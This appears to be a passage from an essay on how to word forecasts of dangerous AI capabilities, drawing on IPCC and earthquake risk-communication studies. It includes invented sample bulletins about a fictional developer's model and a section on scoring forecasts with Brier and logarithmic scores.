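The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives words fixed meanings in its reports. "Unlikely" means a probability below 33 percent, and "very unlikely" one below 10 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words this way. They showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences from an IPCC report, a few of them altered, and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind.

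Of the 65 people who saw only the words, 5 percent gave a range for "very unlikely" entirely below 10 percent, and about half gave a range entirely above 10 percent. Another 67 people could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, but only 8 percent of them gave a range that fitted the definition. The sentences themselves probably caused some of the confusion, since one said it was very unlikely that heat waves would not continue to become more frequent.

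*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger experiment with almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. One group had the table of definitions, while the other saw a number beside the word every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, people interpreted the words as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. People read "very unlikely" as 41 percent on average, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

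FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that adding numerical ranges to the probability words raised the share of correct readings from 27 to 40 percent. For the most extreme words, the share doubled, according to Fordham University. The gain is worthwhile, but most readers still gave an answer outside the intended range. Budescu recommends always printing a numerical range next to the word. An AI forecaster can go further and put the number in the main sentence, so that readers do not have to translate a word.

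Two phrases that convey similar probabilities can also direct attention in opposite ways. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people that compared negative phrases such as "it is unlikely" with positive ones such as "there is a small possibility". In one experiment, 481 British residents estimated the probability each phrase conveyed and then chose a reason to complete the sentence.

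| Wording | Average probability readers gave | Readers who chose a reason why the event would not happen |
|---|---|---|
| "It is unlikely" | 24% | 97% |
| "There is a small possibility" | 19% | 20% |

People judged "unlikely" to mean a higher probability than "a small probability", yet "unlikely" made nearly all of them think of reasons why the event would not happen. They also more often assumed that a scientist who used the word disagreed with colleagues. In a later experiment, a range of 10 to 33 percent directed attention to the event much as "a small probability" did. The wording did not affect how concerned people felt, but it may affect what they do. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier study using a computer game, in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability".

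These readers took "unlikely" to mean about 24 percent, while Budescu's readers took the stronger phrase "very unlikely" to mean 41 percent. The meaning of such words evidently depends on the sentence around them, which is another reason to use numbers. "There is a 4 percent chance that the model will pass" is better than "the model is unlikely to pass". A forecaster who worries that this wording draws too much attention to the danger can add that there is a 96 percent chance that the model will not pass.

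The statement should also give the ratio of the current probability to the usual one, because either the probability or the ratio can mislead on its own, as in the L'Aquila example. The current and usual probabilities must cover the same length of time, or the ratio is meaningless. If no model has yet shown an ability, the forecaster has no record from which to calculate the usual probability and may have to use the average of earlier forecasts. The forecaster should disclose this in the statement.

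### When in the period?

A probability given for a period applies to the whole period, starting now, but readers often miss this. The USGS described one person who heard that there was a 50 percent chance of a damaging aftershock in the next three weeks, and concluded that those weeks would be safe and the aftershock might come afterwards. In fact, aftershocks are most frequent at the start.

Milder forms of this mistake seem to be common. *A tale of two cities* (McClure, Doyle and Velluppillai, 2015) cites earlier volcano research in which people who knew the probability of an eruption within a certain period judged the risk to be higher later in that period. *Interpretations of aftershock advice and probabilities after the 2013 Cook Strait earthquakes* (Doyle, McClure and colleagues, 2020) tested an "anchoring" phrase about time meant to correct the bias. The phrase reduced the bias in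 a forecast for the coming week but not in one for the coming year.

AI forecasts will usually cover months, so a phrase alone may not make clear when the danger is greatest. The USGS gives separate aftershock probabilities for the next day, week, month and year, and an AI forecaster could do something similar. If a 4 percent chance for the quarter includes 1 percent in April, the statement should give both numbers. AI has no equivalent of the Omori law, which describes how aftershocks become less frequent over time, but the danger may be greatest around a known date, such as the end of a training run.

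### Ranges, false precision and disagreement

A figure such as 4 percent can look more exact than the knowledge behind it. Budescu notes that most people avoid precise numbers for this reason. A range is a better solution than a vague phrase, and it seems to reduce trust only slightly.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing an estimate, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the estimate. Others also saw a minimum and a maximum, or a sentence saying that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

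| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Estimate with a numerical range | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Estimate with a verbal warning | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The small drop in trust with a numerical range could have been chance. But when the researchers pooled four experiments, they found a slight, real drop, about a quarter as large as the drop with a verbal warning. They also ran a trial on the BBC News website, in which 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9 percent did not measurably reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians. Adding only the word "estimated" did not convey any uncertainty.

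These results concern measurements of the present and recent past, and people may react differently to a forecast of something that has never happened. In the same experiments, halving or doubling the width of a range did not noticeably change how certain readers thought the number was. Readers can see from a range that a number is uncertain, but they may need a plain sentence to understand how uncertain it is.

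The word "uncertain" can mislead. Schneider, McDowell and colleagues (2022) showed maps of expected aftershocks to 884 people in California, Oregon and Washington in *Effective uncertainty visualization for aftershock forecast maps*. In some trials, two places had the same low forecast, but one forecast was much less certain. The place with the less certain forecast was more dangerous, because the number of aftershocks can be far above a low forecast but not far below it.

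Among people who saw the forecast with no information about its uncertainty, 86 percent happened to choose the more dangerous place, perhaps because of its position on the map. The share was almost the same, 88 percent, among people who saw separate maps of the lowest and highest reasonable numbers. It fell to between 14 and 27 percent when a map labelled the uncertainty as low, medium or high. These readers had just passed a quiz on why high uncertainty can mean more aftershocks, yet many apparently took it to mean that the forecast was poor and the danger smaller. An AI developer that describes a danger as "highly uncertain" may cause the same mistake, so it is safer to say "it could be as low as 1 percent or as high as 10."

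The writer also has to explain where the range comes from. If seven experts put the chance at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 10 percent, the writer can give the middle estimate of 4 percent and say that the estimates run from 1 to 10 percent. This shows readers how much the experts disagree and does not require the experts to settle on one figure. However, the experts may all share a mistaken assumption, so the true probability could lie outside their range.

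Sandman and Lanard warn that journalists and readers tend to skip caveats in parentheses or dismiss them as self-protection. They advise experts to "proclaim their uncertainty". The range around a probability therefore belongs next to it in the main text.

### Reasons, advice and the next update

Readers can judge a number better if they know where it came from, so the writer should say which tests the forecasters used and how much they relied on judgement. The statement should also say what would change the number, such as a model completing more than 20 of the 32 steps of an attack. Setting these conditions in advance makes it harder for forecasters to explain away a worrying result.

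A hazard statement should begin with advice. *The U.S. Geological Survey’s Guide to Communicating Aftershock Forecasts* (2025), a draft for agencies abroad, explains that people struggle to absorb new information after an earthquake. USGS forecasts therefore open with "Be ready for more earthquakes" and tell people how to protect themselves. The guide also recommends explaining that a forecast covers "what can happen but not precisely what will happen", because many languages use the same word for "forecast" and "prediction".

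Different readers need different amounts of detail. According to the guide, engineers can use technical data and may want forecasts for longer periods, while people in a damaged town may need a short, sympathetic message. *Meet the people where they are* (Schneider, Wein and colleagues, 2025) studied users in El Salvador, Mexico and the United States and found that needs varied more by profession than by country. An AI forecaster could write one version for power companies and another for households, with the same probability in both.

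The date of the next update matters because people notice when nothing happens and may think the danger is over. In October 2015 New Zealand's forecasters gave a 50 percent chance of an earthquake of magnitude 5.0 to 5.9 around Christchurch within a year. The area had gone four years without an earthquake above magnitude 5 when a magnitude 5.7 struck on 14 February 2016. The forecasters then raised the probability for the next twelve months to 63 percent, because the earthquake could trigger others.

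Readers also have less reason to suspect that AI warnings are marketing if the statement appears every month in the same format, including in months when the figure falls. Some suspicion will remain if the company chooses the figure itself.

### Replacing the "no evidence" sentence

The company could replace its sentence about the power grid with the following invented one:

> Our current model failed all 20 attempts to take over the replica power system in December. There is a 1 percent chance that this model or a later one of ours will pass the control-system test by 31 March 2027. Our experts' estimates run from 0.2 to 3 percent.

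After 20 failures, the upper limit on the success rate is 14 percent per attempt, and even at that rate a model would pass only about once in 200,000 tests. Nearly all of the 1 percent therefore comes from the chance that a later model will be much better or that testers will find a better way to use this one, and the original sentence covered neither possibility.

### Three sample bulletins

A panel of seven experts issues these bulletins about one AI company, here called Northfield. All the names, dates and numbers in the bulletins are invented.

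The first bulletin covers a quiet period:

> **4 January 2027.** Power companies should keep to their normal safety routines. The chance that a Northfield model will pass the control-system test by 31 March is 1 percent, the usual level for three months. A model that passes could help an attacker cut off a city's power for a day. A model could pass at any time, including this week, and the chance for January alone is about 0.3 percent. Our seven estimates range from 0.2 to 3 percent. We based them on 20 failed attempts in December and on our judgement of the next model. We will publish a new figure within two days if any model completes more than 20 of the attack's 32 steps. The next bulletin is due on 1 February.

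The second comes before a new model:

> **1 April 2027.** Power companies should practise running their networks by hand before 15 May. Households can keep a torch and drinking water ready, as for any power cut. There is a 4 percent chance, or 1 in 25, that a Northfield model will pass the control-system test by 30 June, which would mean it could help an attacker cut off a city's power for a day. That is four times the usual level, but there is a 96 percent chance that no model will pass. About 1 of the 4 percentage points falls in April, and most of the rest after 15 May, when Northfield expects to finish training a new model. Our estimates run from 1 to 10 percent. We raised them because an early version of the model completed 23 steps, up from 15, though we have little experience of how such gains continue. We will lower them if the next version does no better. We will publish the next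 bulletin on 3 May, or within a day of any successful attempt.

The third follows an unexpected onset:

> **11 June 2027.** Power companies should switch off remote access to their control systems wherever they can. On 9 June an unreleased Northfield model passed the control-system test with eight successes in ten attempts. On 1 April we gave this a 4 percent chance. Only 40 Northfield employees can use the model, and a search of its records since 1 May found no attempt to attack a real system. There is now a 10 percent chance that a public model from any company will pass by 11 July and so be able to help an attacker cut off a city's power for a day. The usual chance over a month is 0.5 percent. Some public model may already have the ability, because testers have not yet tried the new method on all of them. Our estimates run from 3 to 30 percent and could change quickly, since we do not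 know why the model improved so fast. We are sending technical details to power companies only. We will issue the next bulletin on 14 June, even if we have learned nothing new.

The third bulletin forecasts a different event because the original one has already happened. It also separates facts from forecasts and describes the search that found no attack, so that readers can judge how much weight to give its result. The panel repeats its April figure and does not apologize for it, because an event with a 4 percent chance should happen about once in 25 such forecasts.

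After some large earthquakes, the USGS also describes three scenarios, labeled "most likely", "less likely" and "least likely". The panel could have done the same in April, with a probability for each. There was a 96 percent chance that no model would pass, a 3 percent chance that one would pass before release, and a 1 percent chance that testers would discover the ability in a model already on sale.

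The evidence for these wordings comes mainly from climate and earthquake science. In Eos, Mizrahi writes that researchers still need to test systematically how best to communicate unlikely events with severe effects, and that forecasting experts want agencies to develop their messages together with users. The panel should therefore test its bulletins on power company staff and ordinary readers before it needs to issue them. It could ask these readers how likely they think the event is, whether it could happen tomorrow, and what they would do.

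### Scoring the statements

If a panel makes 40 separate statements, each giving an event a 5 percent chance, two of the events should happen on average. The table shows how often other results would occur if 5 percent were correct and if the true chance were higher.

| Events among the 40 | True chance 5% | True chance 10% | True chance 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| One to five | 86% | 78% | 16% |
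| Six or more | 1.4% | 21% | 84% |

If none of the forty events happened, that would not be good evidence that the panel had exaggerated the danger, since a well-calibrated forecaster would get that result about one time in eight. Six or more events would be good evidence that the panel had understated it. But if the true chance were twice the stated one, six or more would happen only about a fifth of the time, so forty statements can reveal a large error but are often too few to reveal a twofold one.

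This calculation assumes that the events are independent. One new training method could produce several dangerous abilities in the same month, and the scorer would then learn little more from those events than from one. Monthly bulletins that each cover the next three months also overlap, so the scorer should count only one in three.

A panel needs skill as well as calibration. Scorers can compare the skill of two panels with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

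$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of statements, $p_i$ is the stated probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose one panel says 5 percent in all 40 cases, while another says 2 percent in 30 cases and 14 percent in the other ten. Both expect two events in total. If two events happen and both are among the ten, the first panel scores 0.0475 and the second 0.0412, an improvement of about 13 percent. If only one of the two events is among the ten, the improvement is less than 1 percent, so the scorer needs a long record here too.

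The Brier score also penalizes false reassurance too lightly. When an event happens, a panel that had said 0.1 percent receives a penalty of 0.998, barely worse than the 0.903 for a panel that had said 5 percent. A logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of $-\ln p$ when the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it doesn't, separates the two forecasts much more clearly, with penalties of 6.9 and 3.0. A panel that had said "this will not happen" would receive an infinite penalty, which is appropriate for an anti-alarm that proves false.

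USGS researchers plan to examine their aftershock forecasts separately by the length of the forecast period, the magnitude and the time since the main earthquake (Schneider, Barall and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Forecasting Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts*). AI forecasts should be examined in a similar way, because a good record in quiet months could hide a poor record before new models are released. The issuer should keep every statement in a public archive, including any it later withdraws. Someone other than the forecasters should run the tests used to score the forecasts, so that the forecasters cannot influence the results.

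### Who should issue the statement?

The choice of issuer affects both the quality of the number and whether people believe it.

| | Developer | Regulator | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | Sees results first | Whatever the law lets it demand | Whatever the developer or the law allows |
| Likely pressures | Sales, share price and lawsuits | Blame for panic or for a missed danger | Need to keep its access and funding |
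| Speed | Hours | Probably slow unless it has its own experts | Days, or faster if members prepare |
| Power to act | Can delay or restrict a model | Can compel a developer to act | None |

Even an honest developer can forecast only its own models. A power company wants to know whether any model will gain the ability, and it cannot easily combine forecasts from developers that define the event differently.

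A regulator can require a common definition and demand data from every company. But if it also decides the response, it may be tempted to choose a number that fits its decision. Jordan's commission recommended separating the two jobs.

An independent panel seems the best issuer for the regular bulletins, because it has no product to sell and can compare companies and publish its members' disagreements. New Zealand's 2015 Christchurch forecast is a precedent, since it drew on the judgement of international experts. The panel's weak point is access, because a developer that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also limit what they see or publish. The law should therefore guarantee the panel's access, and the panel's funding should not depend on the companies it assesses.

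The developer would still have to make the first statement in an emergency. If a model unexpectedly passes the test at night, the developer's staff can report the result and restrict access within hours, and the panel can add a probability a day or two later. The developer should also publish its own probability beside the panel's in each regular bulletin. If the developer gives 0.5 percent and the panel gives 4 percent, readers will know to ask what evidence each has that the other lacks.
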